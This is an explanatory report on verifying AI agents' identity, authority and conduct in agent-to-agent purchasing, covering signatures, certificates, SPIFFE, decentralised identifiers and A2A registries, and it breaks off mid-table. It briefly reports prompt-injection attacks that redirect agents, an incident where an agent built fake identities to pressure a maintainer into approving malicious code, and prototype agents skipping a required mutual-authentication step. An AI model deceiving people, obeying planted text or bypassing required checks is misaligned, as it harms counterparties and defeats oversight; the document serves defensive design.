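# Verifying the identity, permissions and reliability of AI agents in multi-agent systems

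## Claims an agent makes and the evidence that can support them

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model works towards a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through tools and observing the outcome. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some have started to let them deal with outsiders. When the outsider is also an agent, each side needs reason to believe what the other claims about itself. People in business use letterheads, signatures, trade references and courts for this. Agents have a partial substitute, drawn mostly from computer security and partly from older research on trust and reputation among software agents.

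Purchases with an agent on both sides are still uncommon. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, and found that few connect agents to one another by design. Agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers still use human negotiators. Payments have moved faster. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, makes a purchase. Most tools for checking agents have therefore been used in real trade only briefly or not at all.

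### The parts of an agent

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is the trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop. It turns the model's output into actions, such as sending a message or placing an order, feeds the results back to the model, and may pause for a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and access to outside services. The operator also writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and usually supplies keys or passwords.

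The phrase "the supplier's agent" is ambiguous. It may refer to the model, which hundreds of other firms may also use, to the supplier's configuration of that model, or to one running copy with its own conversation history (an agent instance), and these can vary separately. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, treat them as distinct types of identity and add a fourth, the authority that a person or organisation has given the software. They warn that conflating the types leads to mismatched solutions. The warning is sound, because a buyer who has confirmed that a supplier uses a reputable model still knows very little about the particular process asking for money.

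### Four claims in one purchase

Suppose a company needs server hardware and lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. The agent finds a supplier it has never dealt with, and the supplier's agent replies with a quote and a request for payment. Reid and colleagues use a similar purchase as an example, but set it in an online marketplace with shared rules and a dispute process. Without the marketplace, the purchasing agent has only what the supplier's agent sends, what it can look up and what it can observe itself.

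The supplier's agent makes four claims, openly or by implication:

- Which agent it is: the supplier's real sales agent, and not an impostor under the same name.
- Whom it acts for: a particular company, its principal, which will answer for what it does.
- What it may do: quote this price, promise this delivery date and take this payment.
- How it will behave: deal honestly and competently, and keep to what it has agreed.

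The purchasing agent makes the same kinds of claims to the supplier, and the supplier wants to know whether the agent really has $20,000 to commit. The relying party is the side that must decide whether to accept a claim.

The claims should be kept apart because each can fail separately. A criminal can copy the supplier's name. A genuine agent may act for a reseller rather than the manufacturer whose products it lists, or it may act for the right company but offer a discount that nobody there allowed. A genuine, properly authorised agent may still sell machines that the warehouse does not have. *Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an attempt at the first and crudest of these failures. During a cyber test, an agent created fake online identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer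 refused.

Much of the current guidance covers only which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "traceable identity", meaning that people can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a useful identity record should contain: the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the extent and duration of its permissions, and enough evidence to reconstruct its actions later. Such a record would help the buyer assign blame after a bad purchase, but it would not help the buyer predict whether a purchase will go badly.

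### Keys and signatures

Most checks on identity and permission rely on digital signatures. A computer generates a matching pair of numbers, a secret key and a public key. The owner guards the secret key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner combines it with the secret key to produce another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature matches the message.

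A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how this can work. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. To sign the message "4", the owner raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The checker cubes 16, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33 again, leaving a remainder of 4, the original message. If somebody changes the message to "5" on the way, the check still gives 4, which doesn't match, so it fails. The exponents 3 and 7 undo each other because of the factors of 33, so anyone who can factor 33 can find the secret key. Real RSA keys commonly use a number with more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number with existing computers. Real systems also reduce the message to a number of fixed length before signing it.

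A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed this exact message, but the message may still be false. Reid and colleagues point out that when a company signs a log of its agent's actions, the signature proves only that the company committed itself to the log's accuracy, not that the actions happened.

An impostor can also record an old signature and replay it. To prevent this, the relying party picks a fresh random number and asks the other side to sign it. The new signature is called proof of possession because only a party that can use the secret key at that moment can produce it.

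The purchasing agent can now be confident that the other side holds the key that matches some public key, but it cannot yet link that key to a company. A certificate provides the link. It is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. The relying party checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it must already have from a source it trusts. Web browsers do this whenever they open a secure site, using a list of issuers that comes with the software. The buyer now relies on the issuer's word for the stranger's name instead of the stranger's own, and the issuer may have checked the name carefully or hardly at all. A certificate is one form of credential, a signed statement about an agent that others can check, and newer formats for agents carry more than a name and a key.

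### Authentication, authorisation and access tokens

Authentication establishes who a party is, while authorisation determines what that party may do. For example, an office badge with a photograph gets an employee through the front door, but somebody with authority over the safe must separately decide whether she may open it.

Online services usually carry that decision in an access token. A server run by or for the resource's owner authenticates a program, then gives it this small piece of data to present with each request. The token contains or points to a list of permissions, called its scope, and normally an expiry time. For example, it might allow a program to create orders up to $20,000 until Friday. The simplest tokens work for anyone who holds them, including a thief who has copied one. Otsuka and colleagues describe a safer kind that requires a fresh signature with every use, so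 a stolen token is useless without the secret key used to sign.

According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Authenticating with a shared key proves only that the caller has the key, and a dozen agents and several people may have it.

An agent's authority is harder to verify when the agent belongs to another company. The buyer can check in its own systems how much its purchasing agent may spend. But the supplier decides internally what its agent may sell, and the buyer cannot see that decision unless the supplier provides a signed statement of it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that decentralised identifiers, a standard for names that do not depend on a single provider, do not by themselves verify legal authority to act.

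### What each kind of evidence can support

The purchasing agent can use credentials, observed behaviour and registries, which are directories that record agents' names, keys, operators and declared abilities. These three sources differ a good deal in what they can establish.

| Claim | Credential | Registry | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent it is | Strong evidence that it holds a key; weaker on which copy it is | Links name and key, if the registry's operator checked them | Weak |
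| Whom it acts for | Strong if the issuer verified the company | A useful cross-check | Almost none |
| What it may do | Strong if the principal signed it and has not withdrawn it | Usually declared abilities only | Past success shows ability, not permission |
| How it will behave | None by itself | None, unless it also holds records of conduct | The main evidence, for similar tasks and conditions |

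An agent's declared abilities are easy to mistake for verified abilities or permissions. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an operator publishes an "Agent Card" that lists the agent's skills and address. Otsuka and colleagues point out that operators write these cards themselves and no third party confirms the contents, so a dishonest operator can publish false claims. Even an accurate card doesn't show everything an agent is permitted to do. For example, an agent that can take payments may not have permission to sell at the price it has just quoted.

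Observed behaviour is poor evidence of an agent's identity because the same model can give different answers to the same input, and a rival can imitate its manner. It is the best evidence of how an agent conducts itself, but the purchasing agent has none about a supplier it has never met. It may not be able to judge the supplier reliably from the negotiation itself either. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games even though the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Werewolf is quite different from procurement, but the result gives buyers some reason not to substitute conversation for checks.

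### Valid identity and bad conduct

An identity check concerns a key at one moment, so passing it is not evidence that an agent will behave well afterwards. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the container, which current methods authenticate, from the content, which they do not. The container is the token or certificate, and the content is the model's weights, its instructions and its next action. An agent that has passed every test can still act outside its mandate a moment later.

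Adding permission checks prevents some improper actions but not all. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with valid permission to issue refunds up to a limit. The access-control system will allow any refund below that limit, even if it needed a manager's approval or the company had suspended refunds at the time. In the hardware purchase, the $20,000 limit will block a $25,000 order but allow a $19,000 order for the wrong machines.

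A buyer can expect more care from a company that has identified itself, because the company has a reputation and assets at stake and can be sued, provided that a court or platform can reach it. This is a weaker reason to expect good behaviour from the company's agent. A well-meaning firm may run an agent that invents delivery dates, and Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter agents as they deter staff. The larger benefit of identity is that it allows people to build up a record of an agent's conduct, which they cannot do if the agent can cheat one buyer and return under a new name.

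### Why agents are harder to identify than people or ordinary programs

AI agents lack a person's continuity and much of an ordinary program's predictability. A person has one body for life and is in one place at a time. An ordinary program has no body, but a given version of it does much the same thing each day, so a company can name it, set its permissions and mostly leave it alone.

AI agents are easy to copy. Anyone who has the files can start as many instances as the hardware allows, and if the files include the secret key, every copy will pass the same identity check. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce that an instance is unique without binding it to hardware, for example by keeping the key in a chip that does not release it. Without that binding, the purchasing agent could agree a price with one copy and send the money to another. Conversely, one party can operate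 under many names and present them as independent agents (Sybil identities).

Many instances are also short-lived. One may start up to answer a single request and shut down within seconds, while the order it placed remains on record. A buyer with a complaint the next morning can no longer take it to that instance, so the link to a principal matters more for an agent than for a shop assistant.

The operator can change the model that produces the quotes while keeping the same name, key and address, and every signature will still verify. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the related point that decentralised identifiers do not ensure that an agent has remained unmodified since it received its credentials. New tools have a similar effect even when the model stays the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the actions open to an agent depend on its tools as well as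 its weights. Either change can make a record of past behaviour out of date.

Finally, text can redirect an agent. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may follow a command that somebody has planted in a web page or a message, an attack called prompt injection. Reid and colleagues report a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, open a new chat connection and respond to messages from an attacker's bot. Similarly, a line in the supplier's catalogue might direct the purchasing agent to pay into a different account. The agent would still pass every identity check, because it would be using its genuine key, which nobody had stolen, and it would stay within its $20,000 limit.

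### What trust can rest on in three settings

How much this matters depends on what the two agents' operators have in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that binds their agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, and trust rests on provenance because the organisation deployed each agent itself. When a company's purchasing agent asks its inventory agent how many servers are in stock, the company can issue keys to both, read both logs and shut either down. Mistakes still happen, for instance when an agent that lacks a permission persuades one that has it to act on its behalf. A company can also leave this setting without noticing, when a supplier starts using an agent to deal with a system the company built for human suppliers.

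Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and share some infrastructure, as in the marketplace version of the hardware purchase. The marketplace can check companies before it admits them, define terms such as "delivery", impose a cooling-off period and settle disputes. The buyer still cannot inspect the supplier's agent, so it relies on the marketplace's diligence and its power to punish members.

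An open environment, such as the one where the purchasing agent meets its unknown supplier, has no common authority, so trust has to rest on verification. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems, because behavioural evidence takes repeated dealings to build up and an adversary can manipulate it. That leaves a company two ways to take part. It can restrict its own agent so tightly that a bad counterparty can do little damage, or it can adopt voluntary standards along with others and check strangers against whatever public registries and reputation systems support those standards. The technical standards for signing and checking identities already exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. The supplier's signature may therefore be valid but trace back to an issuer the buyer knows nothing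 about.

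## Issuing a credential to an agent and checking it

Before signing, an issuer has to choose what the credential will name. In the hardware purchase, the credential could name the supplier, the sales-agent product it licensed from a software firm, the supplier's deployment of that product, one running copy of it, or an exact model and set of instructions. The signature will verify in every case, but the buyer can draw different conclusions from each.

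### What the credential names

| The credential names | The buyer can conclude | The buyer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The principal (the supplier company) | Which company to complain to or sue | Which of the company's programs sent the message, and whether it had authority to |
| The product (a sales agent that a software firm sells) | Who made the software | Who runs this copy of it, and for whom |
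| The deployment (the supplier's configured sales agent) | That a service under the supplier's control is answering | Which copy is answering, and whether the supplier has since changed its model or instructions |
| The instance (one running copy) | That the process answering now is the one that answered a minute ago | What it will do next, and whom to contact once it has shut down |
| The exact model and configuration | That the files match a known version | Who is running them, and what the agent will do with the next message |

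The more specific names go out of date sooner. A company name may stay correct for decades, while a credential for an exact configuration stops matching as soon as somebody edits the system prompt. Issuers make the specific kind with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. Few models come with anything as easy to check. The closest existing document, according to Otsuka and colleagues, is the model card, in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results. A buyer can't confirm from the card that a given agent runs the model described.

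Otsuka and colleagues find most identity-related weaknesses in the configured deployment, where an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or abuse tools without touching the model. This is a problem because a business would most naturally name the deployment on a credential, for example as "the supplier's sales agent". Such a credential stays informative only if the issuer has a rule for how much the supplier may change the deployment before a new credential is required.

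Existing tools tend to identify agents at one level. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a website confirm which company provides a visiting agent but, as Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* points out, not whether the agent's user authorised a particular action. The same article describes a preview from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that identifies individual workloads (running programs), so a company can distinguish agents that share one set of access rights and see in its logs which agent did what. The purchasing agent would need to check at least two levels: the principal, so that somebody answers for the deal, and the instance, so that it places the order with the same process that agreed the price.

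### A short-lived certificate for a running process

Any issuing system has to give a new process its first secret. A password stored in the program's files would go to anyone who copies them. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming running programs that avoids the stored password. The software that usually implements it, SPIRE, looks at the process itself. On the supplier's side the steps would be roughly these:

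1. An administrator writes a rule that links certain properties of a process to a name. For example, a process that starts from a software package with a given hash, under the account "sales", gets the name spiffe://supplier.example/sales-agent.
2. The machine that will run the process proves its own identity to the SPIRE server, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The sales agent starts and asks a SPIRE helper program on the same machine for an identity. It presents no password.
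4. The helper asks the operating system about the process: its account, its program file, the package it came from. The process cannot simply lie, because the operating system supplies the answers.
5. If the answers match the rule, the process receives a secret key and a certificate, signed by the SPIRE server, that links the matching public key to the name. The certificate commonly lasts about an hour, and the helper replaces it before it runs out.

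A stolen key is therefore useful for an hour or less, unless the thief can keep stealing its replacements. Thousands of copies of an agent can match the same rule, so nobody has to enrol them one by one. But the copies normally share a name, so an issuer that wants to tell them apart has to write more specific rules.

Otsuka and colleagues rate ten standards, regulations and guidelines for use with agents. SPIFFE, which they group with a related IETF effort, is the only one they call ready for production. They say it covers identity and leaves authorisation to other systems. It also checks only what the rule specifies, so if the sales agent loads its system prompt from a database, an employee can rewrite the prompt and the agent will still get its certificate.

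The purchasing agent's larger difficulty is checking the signature, because the supplier's own server made it and the buyer has no reason to know that server's public key. Companies that already do business can exchange keys in advance, so SPIFFE is a good choice inside a company or between established partners. A buyer dealing with an unfamiliar supplier needs a third party to vouch for it.

### A self-made name with credentials from others

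A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner can create without anyone's permission. The supplier generates a key pair for its sales agent, creates a DID, and publishes a short DID document that lists the public key and an address for reaching the agent. The document usually sits on a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations run jointly and that none of them can alter alone. The document need not contain a company name or any other fact about the owner, and one person can make a thousand DIDs in an afternoon. If the purchasing agent meets the same DID twice, it can conclude little more than that the same key is in use.

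The facts come in verifiable credentials, which are statements about the owner of a particular DID, written in a standard format and signed by an issuer. To get one, the supplier's agent (the holder) proves to an issuer that it controls the DID. The issuer checks the claim by whatever means it considers adequate, such as looking in the company register, and signs a credential stating that this DID belongs to an agent of this company. The holder keeps the credential in a digital wallet. When the purchasing agent asks the holder who it is, the holder puts the relevant credentials in a presentation, which it signs with its own key. The purchasing agent then checks the issuer's signature on each credential and the holder's signature on the presentation.

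This arrangement has some advantages for agents. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) points out that a holder can replace its keys by updating the ledger, without going back to an issuer, and that a credential can carry almost any kind of claim. The issuer also takes no part in the later conversation. Some versions let the holder reveal less than the whole credential. The decentralised-identity company Indicio gives an example close to the hardware purchase in a September 2026 white paper, described in Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*. A buyer's agent could show that it may spend enough for the purchase without revealing its actual limit. In the hardware purchase, this would keep the supplier from setting its price at the agent's $20,000 limit.

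The issuer of a verifiable credential usually does not examine the running process, so if the supplier replaces the program and leaves the wallet in place, every credential still verifies. A SPIFFE issuer does examine the process, but outsiders do not recognize that issuer. A supplier could combine the two by having an outside issuer vouch for the company and having the company issue hourly certificates to its own processes. The buyer would then follow the signatures from the process to the company to the outside issuer.

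### The buyer's checks, in order

The purchasing agent has now received a credential from the supplier's agent. The checks are much the same however the issuer made it, and each blocks a particular attack.

1. Find the issuer's public key in a source that the buyer already trusts, such as its own company's list or a directory of keys. If the purchasing agent takes the key from the message that came with the credential, an impostor can invent an issuer, sign its own credential and enclose the matching key.
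2. Check the issuer's signature over the whole credential. Otherwise an attacker can take a genuine credential and replace the company name or the public key in it.
3. Send a fresh challenge, a long random number chosen by the buyer. Otherwise an attacker can replay an old answer.
4. Check the signed answer against the public key in the credential, which is the proof of possession. The supplier's agent shows its credential to every customer, so any of them could keep a copy. If the buyer skips this check, the copy is enough to impersonate the supplier.
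5. Check that the signed answer names the buyer as its intended recipient. Otherwise an impostor can relay the challenge to the real supplier's agent and pass its answer back.
6. Check the expiry date. Otherwise a reseller whose contract ended last year can still pass as an authorised one.
7. Check that the issuer has not revoked the credential. Otherwise somebody who stole the secret key yesterday can use it until the credential expires, which may be months away. This step depends on news of the theft having reached a place where the buyer looks.

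The challenge has to be long as well as fresh. With the toy RSA key described earlier (public key 33 and 3, secret key 7), the answer to a challenge of 2 is 29, because 2 to the seventh power is 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33. This key allows only 33 possible challenges, so an eavesdropper who listened to enough sessions could record every answer and then respond to any challenge without the secret key. Real systems commonly use random numbers of at least 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ challenges.

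The relay attack in step 5 is the least obvious of the seven because it uses the genuine secret key. Suppose the purchasing agent has contacted an impostor and sends it a challenge. The impostor opens a second conversation with the real supplier's agent, posing as an ordinary customer, and sends it the same challenge. The real agent signs it. The impostor passes the signature back to the purchasing agent, which sees a fresh answer made with the right key. If the real agent had included the name of its conversation partner in the message it signed, the purchasing agent would have seen the impostor's name and stopped.

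That defence fails if the impostor can claim to be the buyer, so the supplier's agent must check who is connecting to it too. Good protocols also tie the signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so the signature is useless on any other. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, has a mutual mode that does this. Both ends present certificates, and the software handles the challenge and the proof of possession. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview*, a product page from a commercial certificate issuer, lists mutual TLS as the way agents and gateways authenticate each other. The buyer must still choose which issuers to accept and decide whether the name on the certificate belongs to the company it meant to deal with.

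### What happened when language models ran the checks

Ordinary code can carry out all seven checks the same way every time. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues gave much of this kind of work to language models and recorded what went wrong. Their 2025 prototype had two organisations with two agents each. They built one organisation's agents with LangChain and the other's with AutoGen, because agents that meet in practice will probably not share a framework. They put the agents' public keys on a public test ledger operated by the Province of British Columbia.

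A new agent started with a basic credential stating little more than that it belonged to its organisation. It showed this to the organisation's issuing agent, which presented its own credentials and then issued a richer one describing the new agent's role, abilities or permissions. Agents from the two organisations could then use their richer credentials to authenticate each other over Google's A2A protocol. They couldn't use the basic ones because neither organisation had the key to check the other's.

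Conventional software tools made and verified the signatures, which a language model cannot do by itself. The models carried out the rest of the procedure, which a system prompt described in ordinary language. Each model decided which tool to call, what to send to the other agent and when it had finished. The researchers chose this design partly because a language model can interpret free-text claims, for which no fixed rule exists, and can adapt the procedure to circumstances.

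The tests covered several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with 100 runs per model for the issuing procedure in each organisation and 10 for the meeting between organisations. GPT-4.1 completed nearly all runs in the AutoGen organisation and between the two organisations, but few in the LangChain organisation, although the system prompts were largely identical. Some agents incorrectly requested data they had already received. Others authenticated each other and then waited indefinitely. In several runs, a model misspelled or omitted a field when passing on a credential, and the signature check correctly rejected it. Ten runs per model provide only limited evidence about the meeting between organisations, because even ten successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

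Most of these failures were safe, in the sense that the agents failed to reach an agreement they should have reached. The one unsafe failure happened during an issuing procedure. The system prompt required authentication in both directions, but the two agents decided that one direction was enough, and the issuer handed over the credential. Nobody had attacked the system or tried to persuade the agents to do this.

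Even a single case in several hundred runs matters, because an attacker can start as many conversations as he likes. If the rate held, an attacker who opened a thousand conversations could expect to get through about once, and one who actively argued for skipping the check would presumably do better.

The models also made the procedure slow. Looking up keys on the ledger and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time. Nearly all the rest was spent waiting for the models, which had to read and repeat entire credentials at each step. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have conventional code handle the credentials instead. The model would still start conversations, decide whether to share a credential, and interpret claims.

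This seems the right division for the first two tasks. Newer models would probably make fewer copying errors than GPT-4o, but even a better language model adds nothing to a check that should give the same result every time. Using a model to interpret free-text claims is risky because a dishonest holder could persuade a careless issuer to sign a text that contains instructions for the model reading it. A buyer should use the model only to summarise such claims, and use code to check whether the credential passes.

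### Proving which program ran

An agent can pass all seven checks and still be a thief's program using the supplier's stolen key. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, try to prevent this by making the program part of the agent's identity. Their identifier combines hashes of the program and its configuration with an identifier for the owner and a readable name. The owner registers it on the Ethereum blockchain, and the agent must then prove that the registered program is producing its messages.

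The proof comes from a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program and produces, along with the result, a piece of data showing that the result is correct. The data does not reveal the program's private inputs. Write P for the program, x for the inputs that everyone may see, w for the private ones, y for the output and c for the registered hash. Slightly simplified, the proof then establishes that

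P(x, w) = y and hash(P) = c.

The proof shows that a program with the registered hash produced this output from these public inputs and some private ones. A thief who swaps in a different program cannot produce a valid proof, even with the right key, because the program's hash will be different.

An agent in the prototype makes such proofs in sequence. It proves that its owner's face matches a stored template, then that its configuration matches the hash on the blockchain, and then, for each turn of a conversation, that the program processed the turn correctly. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so an attacker cannot drop or reorder turns, for example to skip the step at which the owner authorises a payment. To show its permissions, the agent presents a separate verifiable credential from its owner.

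Lin and colleagues measured the cost of these proofs on an Apple M1 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Step | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Conversation, turn 1 | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Conversation, turn 2 | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Conversation, turn 3 | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

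The buyer's side takes under a tenth of a second. The supplier's agent takes about 2 minutes and 40 seconds for three turns, and at the same rate a 20-turn negotiation would take nearly 14 minutes. The proof grows by about 250 KB with every turn. According to an appendix to the paper, its size stays constant at 150 to 250 KB however long the conversation is, but these measurements contradict that.

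Registering an agent also costs money, because Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Registration uses 507,763 units, about 24 times as many as a simple payment, and each later update to the registered details uses another 128,837. A supplier that adjusts its agent every day would pay the update fee daily, but it might accept both the delay and the fee for a single large contract.

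The proof in the face check shows that two lists of 128 numbers, one submitted as the camera's output and one from the stored template, are sufficiently similar, but not that a camera produced the first list. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who may control the machine that runs the agent. Such an attacker could pass the check by reading the template from the configuration file and submitting it as the camera's output, since the two lists would then be identical.

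### When the model runs on another company's computers

Attestation is signed evidence about what software is running and where. SPIRE's inspection of a process is a simple form. Some processors offer a stronger one, in which the chip hashes a program while loading it into protected memory and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the relying party has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine.

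If the supplier's agent uses another company's model, none of these methods can verify that model, which is the most important part of the agent. The supplier's machine runs only the harness, which sends the model a prompt and receives a reply. This may be a small part of the computation. In the measurements for Binding Agent ID, the program needed only 15 to 19 milliseconds per turn of conversation, excluding the proving, because a remote service runs the model. A buyer who checks the proof can be sure which program handled the reply but learns almost nothing about the model that wrote it.

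Lin and colleagues address part of this problem with zkTLS, a technique for proving that data came over a secure connection from a named server, such as OpenAI's. It would stop the supplier from passing off a reply it wrote itself as the model's.

Doing this properly is harder than the paper suggests. Once a TLS connection is open, both ends hold the same session keys, so the supplier's machine could use them to encrypt an invented reply that looks exactly like a message from the server. Other zkTLS designs deal with this by adding a third party that holds part of the key or watches the traffic. Lin and colleagues describe no such third party, although they assume an attacker may control the supplier's machine.

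Even with that fixed, the proof would show only which server replied, not which model. The provider may have updated the model, switched to a smaller one under heavy load, or added its own instructions before the supplier's prompt. A reply can include the model's name, but the provider chooses that name. To verify the model, the buyer would need the provider to attest to the weights and instructions used for each reply, and would have to trust the hardware or the company behind that statement. Even then, the buyer would have verified only which version replied, and prompt injection can still redirect that version.

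### The missing common issuer

Binding Agent ID also depends on outside trust. To register, an owner must hold a credential from an institution that has verified the owner's legal identity, and someone has to approve that institution. The prototype of Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues likewise relies on trusted issuers, but they leave open how organisations would decide which issuers to trust and how they would share those issuers' identifiers.

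Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. They take Let's Encrypt, a free and automated issuer of website certificates that became nearly universal, as the closest comparison. Its operator, ISRG, offers publicly trusted certificates to the general public under rules that it shares with other issuers, according to its *Combined Certificate Policy and Certification Practice Statement* (2026).

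Two features of the web made this possible. First, a basic website certificate shows only that its holder controls a certain domain name, which a machine can check by asking the applicant to place a given piece of data on the site. Second, browser makers decide which issuers their products accept, so an issuer they accept is immediately useful to almost everybody. Agents have no equivalent of the browser makers, and the claims to be checked are broader. An issuer has no simple way to check that a certain process acts for a certain company and is allowed to sell its servers.

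Part of the web's certificate system already works for agents. If the sales agent answers at an address under supplier.example, a website certificate can show the purchasing agent that it has reached that domain, and a domain the supplier has used for 15 years is decent evidence about the company. The certificate does not distinguish the sales agent from any other program at that address. It also does not help when the sales agent contacts the buyer first or works through someone else's platform.

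Two days after Reid and colleagues published their assessment on 10 August 2026, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported a similar gap within a single government. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity.

Companies have since begun offering credentials for agents or tools for issuing them. *DigiCert AI trust manager enhances security* announces that a product for discovering, managing and verifying an organisation's agents is generally available. DigiCert already issues certificates for websites, so it is better placed than most to do this. Biometric Update's *Equs emerges from stealth with open-source credential SDK for AI agents* covers a free toolkit for issuing and checking agent credentials. Its maker has not named any organisation that uses it in production.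 Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, proposes adapting the ordinary certificate format for agents. The proposal is one author's draft, which the IETF has not adopted.

None of this supplies an issuer that a buyer and an unknown supplier would both be likely to accept, so the finding of Reid and colleagues appears to hold in early October 2026. The problem is now a lack of agreement about which issuers to accept, more than a lack of issuers. Many relying parties also check very little. Biometric Update's article on Indicio cites a test by the security firm DataDome in which roughly 80% of websites let through agents with spoofed identities.

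The most developed proposal for agreeing on which issuers to trust is a trust list, a machine-readable file of accepted issuers. Indicio's white paper recommends such lists for parties dealing with each other for the first time. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest borrowing from eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic identification, which already provides a legal framework for deciding which issuers to trust and publishing the result. However, Otsuka and colleagues note that eIDAS digital wallets are meant for citizens.

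Somebody has to maintain a trust list and answer for its mistakes, and banks are plausible candidates because they must verify their business customers anyway. FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial-crime unit) and four other regulators have said that banks may accept verifiable credentials when they check a customer's identity, but this doesn't oblige any bank to issue a credential to a customer's sales agent. Until there is a shared list, each buyer has to write its own, and its purchasing agent will fail at step 1 with any supplier whose credential issuer isn't on that list.

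## Registering an agent and looking one up

A buyer that has decided which issuers to trust still has to find the supplier's agent. The buyer's agent needs an address to connect to, a key for checking signatures, and some idea of what the supplier's agent sells. A registry can supply all of these, but the reliability of its entries depends on the rules for adding them. Some registries list an agent only after a manager has approved it, while others accept an entry from anyone who pays a small fee.

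### What an entry contains

A full registry entry has six parts.

| Part | For the supplier's agent | Use to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | supplier.example, or a number that the registry assigns | Telling this agent apart from others with similar names |
| Public keys | The key that matches the agent's secret key | Checking signatures |
| Operator | The supplier company | Knowing whom to hold responsible |
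| Address | A web address that accepts requests | Connecting |
| Declared abilities | "Quotes prices for server hardware" | Deciding whether to make contact |
| Status | Active, suspended or retired | Avoiding agents that nobody maintains |

Many real entries lack some of these. An Agent Card, the file in which an operator describes an A2A agent, must include a name, a description, a version, at least one address, a list of skills and some technical settings. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the operator's name and a signature are optional, so a card can follow the standard without naming any company, and there is no status field.

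The card also has a "capabilities" field, which covers protocol features rather than the agent's work. Software enforces these capabilities. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an agent whose card does not offer push notifications must return an error when a client asks for them. Nothing similar enforces the skills listed on the card, and Ghumare describes the examples given under a skill as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

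### From a name to a verified connection

Suppose the buyer's staff have the supplier's domain, supplier.example, from a printed quotation. Under the current version of A2A, the purchasing agent could get from that name to a verified connection like this:

1. It requests the file at https://supplier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json, the standard location for a card.
2. Its software checks the website certificate, which shows that the file came from a server entitled to use supplier.example.
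3. If the card has a signature, the software checks it with a key from a source the buyer already trusts.
4. The card lists one or more addresses in the operator's order of preference, each with the connection format it uses. The purchasing agent takes the first one it supports, and stops if it supports none.
5. It connects to that address and checks the certificate there too.
6. It logs in by the method that the card specifies, asks the supplier's agent for its credential, and runs the seven checks on it.
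7. It compares the company named in the credential with the company it meant to reach.

The second certificate check is needed because the address may be on a different domain. If the supplier rents its sales agent from a software firm, the card might list an address under vendor.example. The certificate there shows only that the buyer has reached the software firm. Until the agent presents a credential, the card is the buyer's only evidence that the firm acts for the supplier.

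The result also depends on where the buyer got the domain. If a criminal sent the quotation and printed supplier-sales.example on it, the first six steps can all succeed and connect the buyer to the criminal's agent. Only the comparison in step 7 can reveal the mistake.

### Who may list an agent

Registries differ mainly in who may write an entry and what anybody checks beforehand.

| Design | Who may write an entry | Check before listing | What a listing shows | What it leaves open |
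|---|---|---|---|---|
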